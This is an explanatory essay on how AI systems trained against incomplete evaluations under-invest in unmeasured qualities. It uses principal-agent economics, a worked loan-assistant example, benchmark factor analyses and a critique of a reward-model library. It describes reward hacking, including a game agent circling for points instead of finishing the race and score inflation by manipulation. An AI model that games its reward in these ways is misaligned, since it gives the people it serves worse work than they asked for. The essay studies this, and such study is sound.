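# When measured quality carries unmeasured quality: correlated dimensions and under-investment in AI output

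## Measured and unmeasured quality, and four ways they can be linked

Measured quality is the part of a piece of work that an evaluation scores and rewards. Unmeasured quality is everything else about the work that matters to the person who asked for it. The distinction comes from the economics of contracts, and it applies to AI systems because developers train and compare them largely on the qualities that someone has found a way to score.

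Suppose a bakery owner pastes a loan agreement into an AI assistant and asks how much she would pay in total if she cleared the loan two years early. She wants the right figure (accuracy), steps that fit together clearly enough for her to explain them to her business partner (coherence), and a short reply (concision). If the clause on early-repayment fees can be read two ways, the assistant should tell her so and sound no more certain than the wording justifies (honest confidence).

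A typical evaluation scores the figure by having a program compare the assistant's final number on each loan question with a known answer. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes twelve benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks, on the public leaderboard of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Most of them report accuracy, a pass rate or a rate of task success. One subtracts points for hallucinations, or made-up statements, so its score partly reflects honest confidence. Another, GDPval, uses tasks from paid professional work and has judges choose between pairs of outputs. Coherence and concision can affect those choices if the judges care about them, but neither is scored separately.

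### Principals, agents and scarce effort

Economists call the party who wants the work and sets the evaluation the principal, and the party whose effort produces the work the agent. The bakery owner is a principal, and so is the developer who trains the assistant. The agent can be the AI system, the company that provides it or a human worker. (In computing, "agent" often means a program that acts through tools; the economic sense is wider.)

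Gibbons's (2001) survey, *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, separates the agent's total contribution, meaning everything the principal cares about apart from wages, from measured performance, the only thing a contract can pay for. Qualities that a contract can cover are called contractible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this vocabulary to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In a human contract, a quality is non-contractible if nobody can observe it, or if the parties can observe it but no court could verify it. The counterpart in AI is a reward that developers do not know how to build. In their example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, but the system circled around the targets that gave points and never finished the race. They regard such gaps as routine and largely unavoidable.

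The benchmark for the damage is the first best, the allocation of effort that the principal would choose if she could see and reward every quality. The first best can still include flaws, because extra effort has drawbacks. The bakery owner would accept a slightly clumsy explanation if polishing it raised the risk of a wrong total. Under-investment means either less effort on a quality than at the first best or less of the quality itself. The two can differ, because a reply may turn out coherent without any effort aimed at coherence.

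For an AI system, effort means computation, which is scarce both when the model writes a reply and when it is trained. A model produces its reply one small piece of text at a time, each piece uses computation, and the provider has to stop somewhere. Computation used to recheck the interest is not available for redrafting the explanation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) starts its model from a fixed budget of this kind and takes it as an axiom that budgets grow over the years but are finite at any given moment. In training, a developer can use only so many practice problems and make only so many adjustments to the model, and has to decide what they should improve.

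Much of that training is reinforcement learning. The designer specifies a reward function, which assigns a value to what the system does in each situation, and the learning algorithm shifts the system towards behaviour that earns more reward. A reward for correctness is about the simplest kind. The developer collects problems that a program can check, such as loan sums with known totals or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times. The program gives an attempt 1 if the final answer passes and 0 if it fails, and the algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. Two attempts that reach the right total earn the same reward, even if one explains itself clearly and the other includes four false starts. But the adjustment affects the whole attempt, including the explanation, so training on correctness can make the model's output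 more or less coherent even though the reward doesn't measure coherence.

### Four meanings of "correlated"

People who say accuracy and coherence are correlated may mean any of four things. To distinguish them, suppose the assistant's replies to loan questions deserve 60 points out of 100 for both accuracy and coherence, and only accuracy earns a reward. The developer then puts ten more units of effort into accuracy, each of which adds one point to it.

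With shared effort, one activity raises both qualities. Working through the repayment schedule month by month catches arithmetic slips and leaves an orderly account of how the total was reached. The spillover is the change in coherence that one more unit of accuracy effort causes. With a spillover of half a point, the ten units take accuracy to 70 and coherence to 65, without any effort aimed at coherence itself. A spillover can also be negative: if the additional checking clutters the reply, coherence might drop to 55.

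The two qualities can need separate work, but work on one can make the other easier to achieve. Once the assistant has the schedule straight, for example, a clear write-up takes less computation. Suppose the assistant already devotes 60 units of effort to coherence, a habit from earlier training on well-written text, and each point of coherence takes one unit. If the accuracy work reduces the effort needed to 0.8 units per point, the same 60 units yield 75 points. This link has no effect if the assistant has no existing motive or habit that leads it to put effort into coherence. The effect can also be reversed, as Gibbons notes of tasks that compete for the agent's attention, where more work on one makes further work on the other harder.

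A correlation between scores is a pattern across many replies or many models. Imagine a small assistant that deserves 40 for both accuracy and coherence, a medium one that deserves 60 for both and a large one that deserves 80 for both. The correlation is perfect, but it does not show how training the medium assistant up to 70 on accuracy would change its coherence. A line through the three pairs of scores predicts that coherence would also reach 70. However, the large assistant is better at everything because it is larger, and more practice on loan sums does not enlarge the medium one. After the training, the medium assistant's coherence will be 65 if the spillover is a half, 60 if it is zero and 55 if it is minus a half. The original scores are the same in all three cases, so we cannot use them to work out the spillover. Comparing replies from a single assistant has the same problem, because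 easy questions get replies that are accurate and coherent, hard ones get replies that are neither, and the difficulty of the question accounts for both.

Co-moving errors are measurement errors that rise and fall together. Suppose a developer occasionally audits coherence, and both the accuracy grader and the coherence grader are too generous to long replies. The two scores will then be correlated even if the underlying qualities are unrelated, and making replies longer will raise both scores without improving accuracy or coherence.

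Gibbons uses a small version of the multi-task model that Holmstrom and Milgrom introduced in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The agent chooses two actions, a₁ and a₂. Total contribution is y = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + ε and measured performance is p = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + φ, where the f's and g's are the effects of each action on y and p, and ε and φ are disturbances outside the agent's control. The agent receives a salary plus a bonus of b for each unit of p, and effort costs ½a₁² + ½a₂². An agent who cares about expected pay but not risk raises each action until one more unit costs as much as it earns, which gives a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂. Neither expression contains ε or φ, so however closely the disturbances make y and p move together, they don't change the agent's effort.

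In the extreme case in Gibbons's survey, y = a₁ + ε and p = a₂ + φ, so a bonus based on p increases only a₂, which is worth nothing to the principal. If the two disturbances are identical, y and p are perfectly correlated as long as effort stays constant, and an observer who had only past results would judge p an ideal measure to reward. In the survey's milder business example, accounting earnings and a firm's share price correlate because both follow the business cycle, yet a bonus based on earnings gives a manager reason to neglect the long run. Gibbons takes the argument from the economist George Baker, whose published version, *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), treats the distortion in a measure separately from its risk.

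Work on a measured quality can improve an unmeasured one only if the same effort improves both, or if work on the first makes work on the second easier. Scores that move together may result from either link, but they are equally consistent with neither being present.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

The confusion is easy to make in AI because benchmark scores correlate so strongly. Zhu analysed a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026 and found 96 model configurations (one model at one setting of reasoning effort) with scores on all twelve benchmarks, which range from graduate-level science questions to multi-step banking tasks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. A single component, in effect one weighted average of the twelve scores, accounted for 79.4% of the variation.

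The analysis does not show that training a model on any one of these tests lifts all the others, partly because a model's release date statistically accounts for about half of the variation in the common factor. When Zhu removed the date trend from every benchmark, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty is wide enough to include no fall at all. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used a different leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor there appears to be a proxy for model size. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, makes a similar point about comparisons over long periods. Its data for one benchmark run from GPT-2 XL, of 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, of 2025, and models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any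 test. A newer model differs from an older one in its data, its methods and often its size, and further training on one score leaves most of those differences unchanged.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two worlds that could produce the factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but scores still rise together because customers want all of these abilities and developers invest in them all. Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds, but the difference matters for free-riding because spillovers are large in the deep world and close to zero in the contingent one.

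Epoch AI finds a weak hint of the contingent world in a second, much smaller component. On this component, Anthropic's Claude models stood out as strong at agentic tasks (multi-step work with tools) and comparatively weak at vision and mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models' advanced mathematics had apparently not improved as much. The component is only borderline significant, and the essay does not rely on it heavily.

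The factor may also weaken when developers start to specialise. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that the first component explained 92% of the variation on four older benchmarks for models from March 2023 to March 2024, when laboratories mostly made their models bigger. For models from September 2024 onwards, after training for long step-by-step reasoning had arrived, the share was 64%. The later group contains only four models, so the drop may be an accident of the sample, and Krakauer presents such results as provisional. If the drop is real, the strength of the co-movement depends on what developers were doing at the time, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if they did something else.

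All these analyses are limited to relationships among measured qualities. A strong common factor among accuracy scores is not evidence of how coherent the replies are, because the data include no separate coherence score.

### The claim about free-riding

Wang and Huang argue that an AI system trained under an evaluation that misses some qualities will put too little effort into them. In a brief remark, which they do not prove, they add that unmeasured qualities may "free-ride" on work done for measured ones if the qualities are correlated in production. For example, reasoning effort may improve both accuracy and coherence. They also write there that this correlation reduces the under-investment but does not eliminate it, as long as some unmeasured quality is imperfectly correlated with every measured one.

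A developer who rewards only right answers will get some coherence as well, but less than the developer would choose if coherence could be scored. Throughout the claim, "correlated in production" must mean that the same effort affects both qualities. The three assistants in the example above had perfectly correlated scores, yet effort on the measured quality may have done nothing for the unmeasured one. The word "softens" also assumes that the spillover is positive, since a negative one would make the neglect worse.

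"Free-riding" here means that unmeasured quality improves as a by-product of effort on measured quality. For example, the bakery owner's explanation becomes easier to follow because the assistant was working harder on the total. In everyday economics, a free rider is a person who enjoys what others pay for without contributing, but nobody is shirking in the sense used here.

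## A fixed reasoning budget: how far accuracy carries coherence

Wang and Huang's remark about free-riding comes from a March 2026 preprint. Its main result concerns a simpler case, in which each quality depends only on the effort put into it. An agent divides a budget of B units of effort among N qualities, and the evaluation covers only K of them. Returns diminish, so the first bit of effort on a neglected quality improves it a lot and each further unit adds less.

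The principal values one more unit of quality i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ if that quality is measured. Wang and Huang assume that the agent maximises λR + (1 − λ)W, where R is the total reward and W is the total value to the principal. The weight λ is the alignment gap, the share of the agent's behaviour that the evaluation drives. It ranges from 0, for an agent that fully shares the principal's aims, to 1, for one that cares only about the evaluation. Developers cannot set λ directly, because it reflects how far training has brought the system to value what the principal values.

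The blend gives every quality an effective weight. For a measured quality it is λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ, and for an unmeasured one it is (1 − λ)wᵢ, because R leaves that quality out. Wang and Huang divide the effective weight by the true weight wᵢ and call the result the distortion index, Dᵢ. Every unmeasured quality therefore has the same index, 1 − λ. They advise developers to rank qualities by the index and to expect under-investment where it is low and over-investment where it is high.

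In their Proposition 1, the agent puts less than the first-best effort into unmeasured qualities whenever K is smaller than N and λ is above zero. Dividing all the effective weights by 1 − λ shows why. The division changes none of the agent's choices, but unmeasured qualities now have exactly the weights the principal would give them, while each measured quality has its true weight plus a bonus of λrᵢ/(1 − λ). The bonus draws effort to the measured qualities, and because the budget is fixed, that effort has to come from the unmeasured ones. The result holds however the developer spreads the reward over the measured qualities, as long as no reward is negative and at least one is positive.

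This reasoning depends on each dimension of quality being produced separately. If checking the interest calculation also makes the explanation clearer, moving effort from the explanation to the calculation both lowers and raises coherence, and Proposition 1 does not establish which effect is larger. Wang and Huang point out that their first axiom, which says only that quality has several dimensions, allows such links. But the proof does not, so the remark that under-investment persists needs a separate argument.

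### Adding the spillover

This constructed example links coherence to accuracy, using numbers chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from a real system. The loan assistant has 100 units of effort, of which it spends e₁ on checking the calculation and e₂ on redrafting the explanation. Accuracy is √e₁. Coherence is √e₂ + s√e₁, so each point of accuracy adds s points of coherence. The bakery owner values a point of either quality at 1. The developer rewards each point of accuracy with 1 and gives no reward for coherence, and λ is 0.5.

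Half of the assistant's objective is then accuracy, and the other half is accuracy plus coherence. Altogether it maximises accuracy plus half of coherence, which in terms of the two kinds of work is

(1 + s/2)√e₁ + ½√e₂.

The bakery owner would prefer it to maximise (1 + s)√e₁ + √e₂. The marginal return on each kind of work is that work's weight divided by 2√e. The best split makes the two returns equal, so √e is proportional to the weight, and effort is proportional to the weight squared.

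Without a spillover, the assistant's weights are 1 and ½. Their squares are 1 and ¼, so it spends 80 units on checking and 20 on redrafting, while the owner would split the effort evenly. She gets √20 = 4.47 points of coherence instead of the first-best √50 = 7.07. The assistant thus puts 40% of the first-best effort into redrafting and delivers 63% of the first-best coherence. The distortion index for coherence is 0.5, which matches neither figure because the index compares weights, not the effort or quality that results from them. The index for accuracy is 1, but the assistant still spends 80 units on checking where the owner wants 50, because the split of a fixed budget depends on the weights relative to one another.

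The same calculation for other spillovers gives these results:

| Spillover s | Assistant's split, checking / redrafting | First-best split | Redrafting effort, share of first best | Coherence, share of first best | Total value, share of first best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 69 / 31 | 20 / 80 | 38% | 21% | 87% |
| 0 | 80 / 20 | 50 / 50 | 40% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 86 / 14 | 69 / 31 | 45% | 86% | 98% |
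| 1 | 90 / 10 | 80 / 20 | 50% | 94% | 99% |

As s rises from 0 to 1, the shortfall in coherence shrinks from 37% to 6%. Redrafting recovers much less relative to its first-best level, from 40% to 50%. The assistant does half as much redrafting as before, but the owner would also want less of it, 20 units instead of 50, because checking now improves coherence too. Wang and Huang write of under-investment in effort, which free-riding reduces only slightly in this example. The assistant still seriously neglects redrafting, although readers would find little loss of coherence in its replies.

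A stronger spillover narrows the gap further without closing it. At s = 4, coherence reaches 99.8% of the first best, but redrafting effort is still only 70% of what the owner would choose. A negative spillover widens the gap. If checking clutters the reply and s is −0.5, the owner wants only 20 units of checking, but the assistant does 69, and coherence falls to about a fifth of its first-best level.

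Free-riding matters most when the assistant cares only about the score (λ = 1). It then does no redrafting, so any coherence in the reply is a by-product of checking. Coherence is 0% of its first-best level at s = 0, 52% at s = 0.5 and 75% at s = 1.

A larger budget does not change these percentages. With 200 units instead of 100, the assistant and the owner would both divide the effort in the same proportions, and every quality would be √2 times as high. A model that reasons for longer would give the bakery owner a more coherent reply, but the reply would still be the same percentage below what the larger budget makes possible.

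Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, reach a related conclusion in a more general model. Their budget is test-time compute, the computation an AI model uses while it answers, and the prompt sets the AI model's goal. The reward depends on features of the form Fⱼ = fⱼ(Σᵢ αⱼᵢxᵢ), where the x's are characteristics of the output and αⱼᵢ is the contribution of characteristic i to feature j, so one characteristic can contribute to several rewarded features. They prove that a larger budget scales up the outputs a designer can obtain but adds no new mixes of characteristics, and they build on earlier work showing that no reward can produce certain mixes.

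Their agents pursue only the reward, as if λ were 1. No reward can make such agents do certain things. A simple example is redrafting that contributes to no rewarded feature, if no other constraint ties the characteristics together. A designer can overcome some of these limits by giving several copies of a model different goals and combining the outputs. Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan illustrate this with language models that compile lists of references.

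### Why spillovers cannot turn neglect into surplus

The shortfall in the table does not depend on the square roots. Let M be the total value of all the measured qualities and U the total value of all the unmeasured ones. There can be any number of each, and every kind of effort can affect any of them, for better or worse. The principal wants M + U to be as large as possible. Suppose the evaluation pays for measured qualities in proportion to their true values, so that R = cM for some positive number c. The agent then maximises λcM + (1 − λ)(M + U). As long as λ is below 1, dividing by 1 − λ turns this into

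aM + U, where a = 1 + λc/(1 − λ).

Since a is greater than 1, the agent shares the principal's concern for unmeasured quality but gives extra weight to measured quality. In the loan example a is 2.

Write M\* and U\* for the values at the first best and M′ and U′ for the values the agent delivers. The principal and the agent choose from the same set of possible allocations, so neither of them could do better, by their own standard, with the other's choice:

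M\* + U\* ≥ M′ + U′

aM′ + U′ ≥ aM\* + U\*

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (a − 1)(M′ − M\*) ≥ 0, so M′ ≥ M\*. The first line rearranges to U\* − U′ ≥ M′ − M\*, whose right-hand side is therefore not negative, so U′ ≤ U\*. If λ is 1, the agent maximises M alone, so M′ ≥ M\* holds immediately and the last step is the same.

The argument holds without any assumption about spillovers, so the combined value of the unmeasured qualities cannot exceed its first-best level, however strongly they depend on the measured ones. The same comparison between two agents with different values of a shows that unmeasured value also never rises when λ or the reward rate c increases.

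The second inequality also limits the shortfall in unmeasured value, since it rearranges to U\* − U′ ≤ a(M′ − M\*). The shortfall is therefore at least as large as the excess of measured value and at most a times as large. At s = 0.5, the assistant delivers 0.96 points more accuracy than the first best and 1.35 points less coherence, below the upper bound of 1.93. This bound helps explain why spillovers reduce the neglect of coherence. When checking improves both qualities, the owner already wants a lot of it, so the assistant can't overdo accuracy by much and therefore can't fall far short on coherence.

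The argument is about value, so it does not guarantee that the agent puts too little effort into every unmeasured quality. An assistant that fills its reply with unnecessary calculations might put more effort into tidying up than the owner would have wanted and still give her a less readable explanation. The argument also assumes that the set of possible allocations stays the same however the evaluation rewards the agent, which fails if stronger rewards can increase total effort.

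### Where the claim fails

"Never larger" allows unmeasured value to be exactly at the first best. Suppose coherence is √e₁ + 0.01e₂, so each unit of redrafting adds only a hundredth of a point. Redrafting changes coherence but not accuracy, so the two are imperfectly correlated. Yet even with all 100 units on checking, another unit of checking would add about 0.1 to the owner's total value, and a unit of redrafting only 0.01. She wants no redrafting and the assistant does none, so nothing is lost. The owner and the assistant have different aims, but both would spend the last unit of effort on checking.

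The example meets Wang and Huang's condition of imperfect correlation and still has no under-investment. A better condition is that the first best includes some dedicated effort, which improves an unmeasured quality but no measured one. At the first best, the owner has already balanced redrafting against checking, so moving a little effort from one to the other makes almost no difference to her. The assistant gives accuracy extra weight, so it benefits from moving effort to checking and does so. The neglect is then strictly positive, as long as returns change smoothly and checking still improves accuracy. Wang and Huang's assumption about returns would guarantee some dedicated effort at the first best if it applied to such effort, because the first bit of redrafting would always be worth doing.

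It also matters that rewards are proportional to the owner's values. Suppose a program checks the total and whether the reply follows the bank's template. Accuracy is √e₁, compliance with the template is √e₂, and coherence is purely a by-product of checking, so it is also √e₁. All three are worth 1 to the owner, and the first best is 80 units of effort on checking and 20 on the template. If the developer sets a reward of 1 for each measured quality, the assistant splits its effort 69 to 31 and coherence is 7% below the first best. If she sets rewards of 4 for accuracy and 1 for the template, the split becomes 90 to 10 and coherence is 6% above the first best. Total unmeasured value is then also too high, because coherence is the only unmeasured quality here.

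If accuracy and coherence were produced separately, such a lopsided reward could not have that effect, because any effort it drew to accuracy would be taken from coherence. With spillovers, over-rewarding accuracy also benefits the qualities that improve with it. Over-rewarding a quality with a negative spillover would make the neglect worse than a proportional reward does. Human raters who favour long or flattering replies may set rewards of this kind.

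Even when rewards are proportional, the result applies only to the total of the unmeasured qualities. This example drops the template and adds concision, which the developer does not measure. Coherence is still √e₁, and concision is √e₃, where e₃ is the effort spent on cutting the reply down. All three qualities are worth 1, the developer rewards only accuracy, at a rate of 1, and λ is again 0.5. The first best is 80 units of effort on checking and 20 on cutting, but the assistant chooses 90 and 10. Coherence ends up 6% above the first best and concision 29% below it. Their combined value falls from 13.42 to 12.65, so there is still overall neglect, all of it in concision. If the developer audited only coherence, she would conclude that free-riding had solved the problem.

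### Which quality to score next

Suppose the developer can afford to score one more quality in this three-quality example. The distortion index gives her no help, because coherence and concision are both unmeasured and both have an index of 0.5. Coherence may look like the natural choice, since it is worth as much to the owner as concision and users may well complain about it more often. She would pay 1 for each point of whichever quality she adds, and the results would be as follows:

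| Scored qualities | Split, checking / cutting | Coherence against first best | Concision against first best | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 / 10 | +6% | −29% | 22.14 |
| Accuracy and coherence | 94 / 6 | +8% | −46% | 21.83 |
| Accuracy and concision | 69 / 31 | −7% | +24% | 22.19 |
| All three | 80 / 20 | 0 | 0 | 22.36 |

Scoring coherence makes the owner worse off. It adds a second reward for checking, which the assistant was already doing too much of, and the extra checking takes effort away from concision. The loss relative to the first best more than doubles. Scoring concision instead recovers about 23% of the loss. The gain is modest because the assistant now cuts too much.

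The spillover causes the damage in the second row. If each of the three qualities needed separate work and produced √e, scoring accuracy alone would give a total of 16.33, scoring a second quality would raise it to 16.67 whether that quality was coherence or concision, and scoring all three would give 17.32. Wang and Huang advise developers to extend coverage on high-risk qualities, and say that better evaluation can improve outcomes as long as the agent does not degrade the evaluation. With the spillover, how well that advice works depends heavily on which quality the developer adds.

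The developer can compare the options by drawing the owner's weights on checking and cutting, 2 and 1, as one arrow and the assistant's weights as another. With square-root returns and a fixed budget, total value as a share of the first best is the cosine of the angle between the arrows, so a smaller angle is better. The angle is 8.1 degrees when the developer scores accuracy alone, 12.5 degrees when she adds coherence and 7.1 degrees when she adds concision instead. Economists have used the same cosine to express what Baker calls the distortion of a performance measure. To work out the angle, the developer needs to know which activities produce each quality, not just how important each quality is.

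Wang and Huang consider the objection that a single overall judgement could cover every quality. They reply that one number gives the agent only one direction in which to improve and leaves all others uncontrolled. But the reward in their own model is already a single number, and its effect depends on how it weights each quality. A judge who weighed accuracy, coherence and concision exactly as the bakery owner does would lead the assistant to improve in the direction she wants and restore the first best, but such a judge is hard to find or train.

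If the developer scored nothing, the assistant would divide its 100 units exactly as the owner wishes, because it would be guided only by the half of its objective that it shares with her. The budget is fixed and the assistant spends all of it with or without rewards, so rewards can only distort the split. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether evaluation is worthwhile, though it shows well how an evaluation divides a given amount of reasoning.

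The developer could also try to reduce λ, so that the assistant cares more about what the owner wants. Wang and Huang call this a complement to wider evaluation, but their formula implies that they are closer to substitutes. In the original two-quality example without a spillover, scoring coherence as well raises total value by 0.73 when λ is 0.5 and by 3.20 when λ is 0.9. Wider evaluation is worth more when the assistant's own aims are poorly aligned, because there is more for it to correct. With a spillover of 1, the gains fall to 0.22 and 1.54, because free-riding already achieves part of what wider evaluation would.

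The owner may do better with an assistant whose aims differ from the owner's. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026), a theory of how companies choose managers, shows that investors may prefer a manager who is biased towards the activity they measure badly, such as social impact, over one who shares their preferences. They can then reward the well-measured activity, such as profit, more strongly without distorting how the manager allocates resources. The same is true in the loan example. If the assistant's own aims counted coherence and concision twice, half of its objective would be accuracy and the other half would be accuracy plus twice the rest. These add up to what the owner values, so the assistant would choose the first best whatever the spillovers. However, the bias has to match λ and the reward. If the developer later stopped rewarding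 accuracy, the same bias would make the assistant neglect it.

Spillovers also affect Wang and Huang's second proposition, about agents that use tools. They argue that the number of qualities grows with the number of possible interactions between tools, while the money for evaluation grows more slowly, so the share of qualities evaluated shrinks towards zero. That share is a poor measure of total neglect if many of the new qualities benefit from work the agent already does. Wang and Huang propose testing their prediction by giving the same base model increasingly large sets of tools and measuring qualities outside the evaluation. If spillovers matter, the decline should be concentrated in qualities that need dedicated effort, and an average over all unmeasured qualities could hide it.

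### The distortion index in software

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an open-source library that analyses reward models and includes a version of the distortion index. Reward models are trained on preferences between replies to give each reply a score, which developers use as the reward when they train a language model.

To compute the index, the user lists the qualities of interest and supplies probes for them. Each probe is a pair of replies to the same prompt, one preferable to the other, with labels for the qualities it tests. The library records how much higher the reward model scores the preferable reply and rescales these gaps to run from 0 to 1. It then combines the rescaled gaps, written c, into an effective coverage for each quality:

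C = 1 − (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)…

Two probes with gaps of 0.5 and 0.4 give a coverage of 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The quality's index is 1 minus the ratio of its coverage to the highest coverage of any quality on the list. If the highest coverage is 0.9, the index is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22.

A high value in the library means that the evaluation covers a quality poorly, whereas a low value in Wang and Huang's formula indicates neglect. A developer who applied their ranking rule to the library's values would worry about the wrong qualities. The library's calculation also leaves out λ, the true value of each quality and any effect that work on one quality has on another. Because it compares each quality with the best-covered one, the best-covered quality always gets a distortion of zero, even if its own coverage is weak.

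The *reward-lens* library gives any quality without probes the maximum distortion of 1, regardless of everything else. In a code example on Nadaf's 2026 project page for the library, the user supplies probes for helpfulness and safety but an empty list for honesty. According to the example's comments, the report will show honesty as likely to be hacked, that is, sacrificed in the pursuit of reward. If a developer listed accuracy, coherence and concision for the loan assistant but had probes only for accuracy, the library would assign a distortion of 0 to accuracy and 1 to each of the other two. The warning would be right about concision but wrong about coherence, which is above its first-best level in the three-quality example.

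Users can attach more than one label to a probe, so a pair of replies that differ in both accuracy and coherence could count towards the coverage of both. That would lower the distortion of coherence, but the labels would only record that the test involves both qualities, not whether training a model to get more totals right makes its explanations clearer.

The library has a separate tool that comes closer to measuring links between qualities. For each quality, it takes pairs of replies that differ on that quality, averages the difference in the reward model's internal activity, and treats the result as that quality's direction. It then computes the cosine between two qualities' directions and classifies the qualities as aligned if it is above 0.5 and in conflict if it is below −0.3. Nadaf applied the tool to helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity in two reward models, Skywork and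 ArmoRM. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so no pair was in conflict.

High cosines show that the reward model represents the qualities in similar ways. This could be because the same work improves both qualities, or because the reward model confuses one with the other, in which case a language model trained on its scores might improve only one. The distortion index does not use the cosines. Nadaf's experiments are another reason to be cautious about inferring causes from a reward model's internal structure. In the two models, the parts that seemed to contribute most to a score were not reliably the parts whose replacement changed it most. The average rank correlations between apparent contribution and the effect of replacement were −0.26 and −0.03.

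For agents with tools, the library multiplies the index by log₂(2ᵀ/(T + 1) + 1), where T is the number of tools, and caps the result at 1. Nadaf calls this factor heuristic. With ten tools the factor is about 6.6, so any quality with an original index above roughly 0.15 gets an adjusted index of 1. The adjusted index then cannot rank those qualities against each other, however much their spillovers or original coverage differ.

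Nadaf has not yet tested whether the index predicts neglect. The proposed experiment would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, compute the index, train a language model against that reward model and check whether the omitted quality is the one that deteriorates. If that quality benefits from work on the measured ones, as coherence does in the three-quality example, it might deteriorate little and make the index look wrong. A quality that needs dedicated effort might deteriorate and make the index look right. Running the experiment once with each kind of quality would also test free-riding directly, because the index would be the same in both runs and only the spillover would differ.

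## The teacher paid for test scores: effort that can grow, and how strongly to reward it

When total effort is fixed, a reward for accuracy can only move effort from one kind of work to another. But a person or a company can work harder when the pay is better, so a reward may also raise total effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled agents of this kind, and they illustrate the model with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' scores on standardised tests.

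Supporters of paying teachers for test scores expected them to work harder. Opponents replied that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and good speech and writing to drill the basic skills that the tests cover. In the model, either side can be right, depending on whether teaching one kind of skill makes it easier or harder for the teacher to teach the other.

### The best reward on the tested task

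The teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into higher-order thinking. The test score is x = t₁ + ε, where ε is luck with variance σ². Nobody can measure higher-order thinking. The school pays a salary plus b for each point of x.

The teacher's private cost of effort, C(t₁, t₂), is net of any enjoyment she gets from the work. Subscripts on C stand for rates of change. C₁ is the cost of one more unit of t₁, and C₁₁ is the rate at which that cost rises as she does more of t₁. C₂ and C₂₂ are the equivalents for t₂. The cross-partial C₁₂ is how much one more unit of either task changes the cost of the next unit of the other. It is negative when the tasks help each other and positive when they compete. V₁ and V₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each task.

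The teacher puts effort into each task until the burden of one more unit equals the pay it brings, so C₁ = b and C₂ = 0. She still teaches some thinking skills without extra pay, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers want to, and she stops when another unit would become a burden.

Now suppose the school wants one more unit of t₁. That unit changes C₂ by C₁₂, and the teacher brings C₂ back to zero by changing t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂. This ratio is the spillover in their model. After this adjustment, the cost of the next unit of t₁ is higher by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, so the school has to raise b by that amount.

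The best b maximises the joint surplus, which is the value to the school minus the teacher's cost of effort and minus ½rb²σ². The last term is the compensation she needs for income that depends on luck, and r is her aversion to risk. The salary only divides the surplus between the two parties. One more unit of t₁ adds V₁ − V₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the school's value. It costs the teacher b, because C₁ = b and the accompanying change in t₂ costs her nothing at the margin. The higher b also raises the compensation for risk by rσ²b(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂). When the gain equals these two costs,

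b = (V₁ − V₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of a unit of test teaching plus the value of its spillover. The school should therefore pay more for test results than it would if it looked at those results alone when the tasks help each other, and less when they compete. The denominator lowers the reward when the teacher dislikes risk, when scores depend heavily on luck, or when test effort responds weakly to pay. C₁₂ is squared in the denominator, so a link of either sign makes test effort more responsive to pay and reduces the effect of risk.

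The formula has no separate term for links in the value to the school. Students who can reason may benefit more from knowing their times tables, but this affects the formula only through V₁ and V₂. Only the link in the teacher's own costs changes her behaviour.

The formula also covers effort that raises two qualities at once, such as when checking a loan calculation makes the explanation clearer. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that one can redefine effort as the result it produces. If checking also yields some coherence, the assistant needs less redrafting to reach a given level of it, so the link in production appears in the formula as a negative C₁₂.

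The risk term can still matter for an AI model in training, even though the model does not demand compensation for an unlucky reward, because Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manipulation can take the place of luck. If the agent can inflate the score with some effort, a stronger reward leads to more wasteful inflation. For a suitable choice of how much effort inflation takes, the best reward is exactly the same as in the version with luck. They mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her students answers to the statewide tests.

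### When the tasks compete for the same attention

A large positive C₁₂ can make the numerator negative. Under the formula, the school would then penalise good scores. A teacher can usually lower scores easily, so a penalty would achieve nothing useful and the best reward is zero, even if the tests are perfectly accurate.

The two tasks compete completely when the strain on the teacher depends only on her total effort, t₁ + t₂, so that an hour of either is equally tiring. If test preparation pays a little and thinking skills pay nothing, she has no reason to spend time on thinking skills. She will do both only if both pay the same. Since nobody can measure thinking skills, their rate is zero, so the rate for test results has to be zero as well and the school should pay a fixed salary.

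This works only if a teacher on a fixed wage still puts in some effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people like to work up to some limit. The salaried teacher works up to that limit and doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she is willing to divide it as the school asks.

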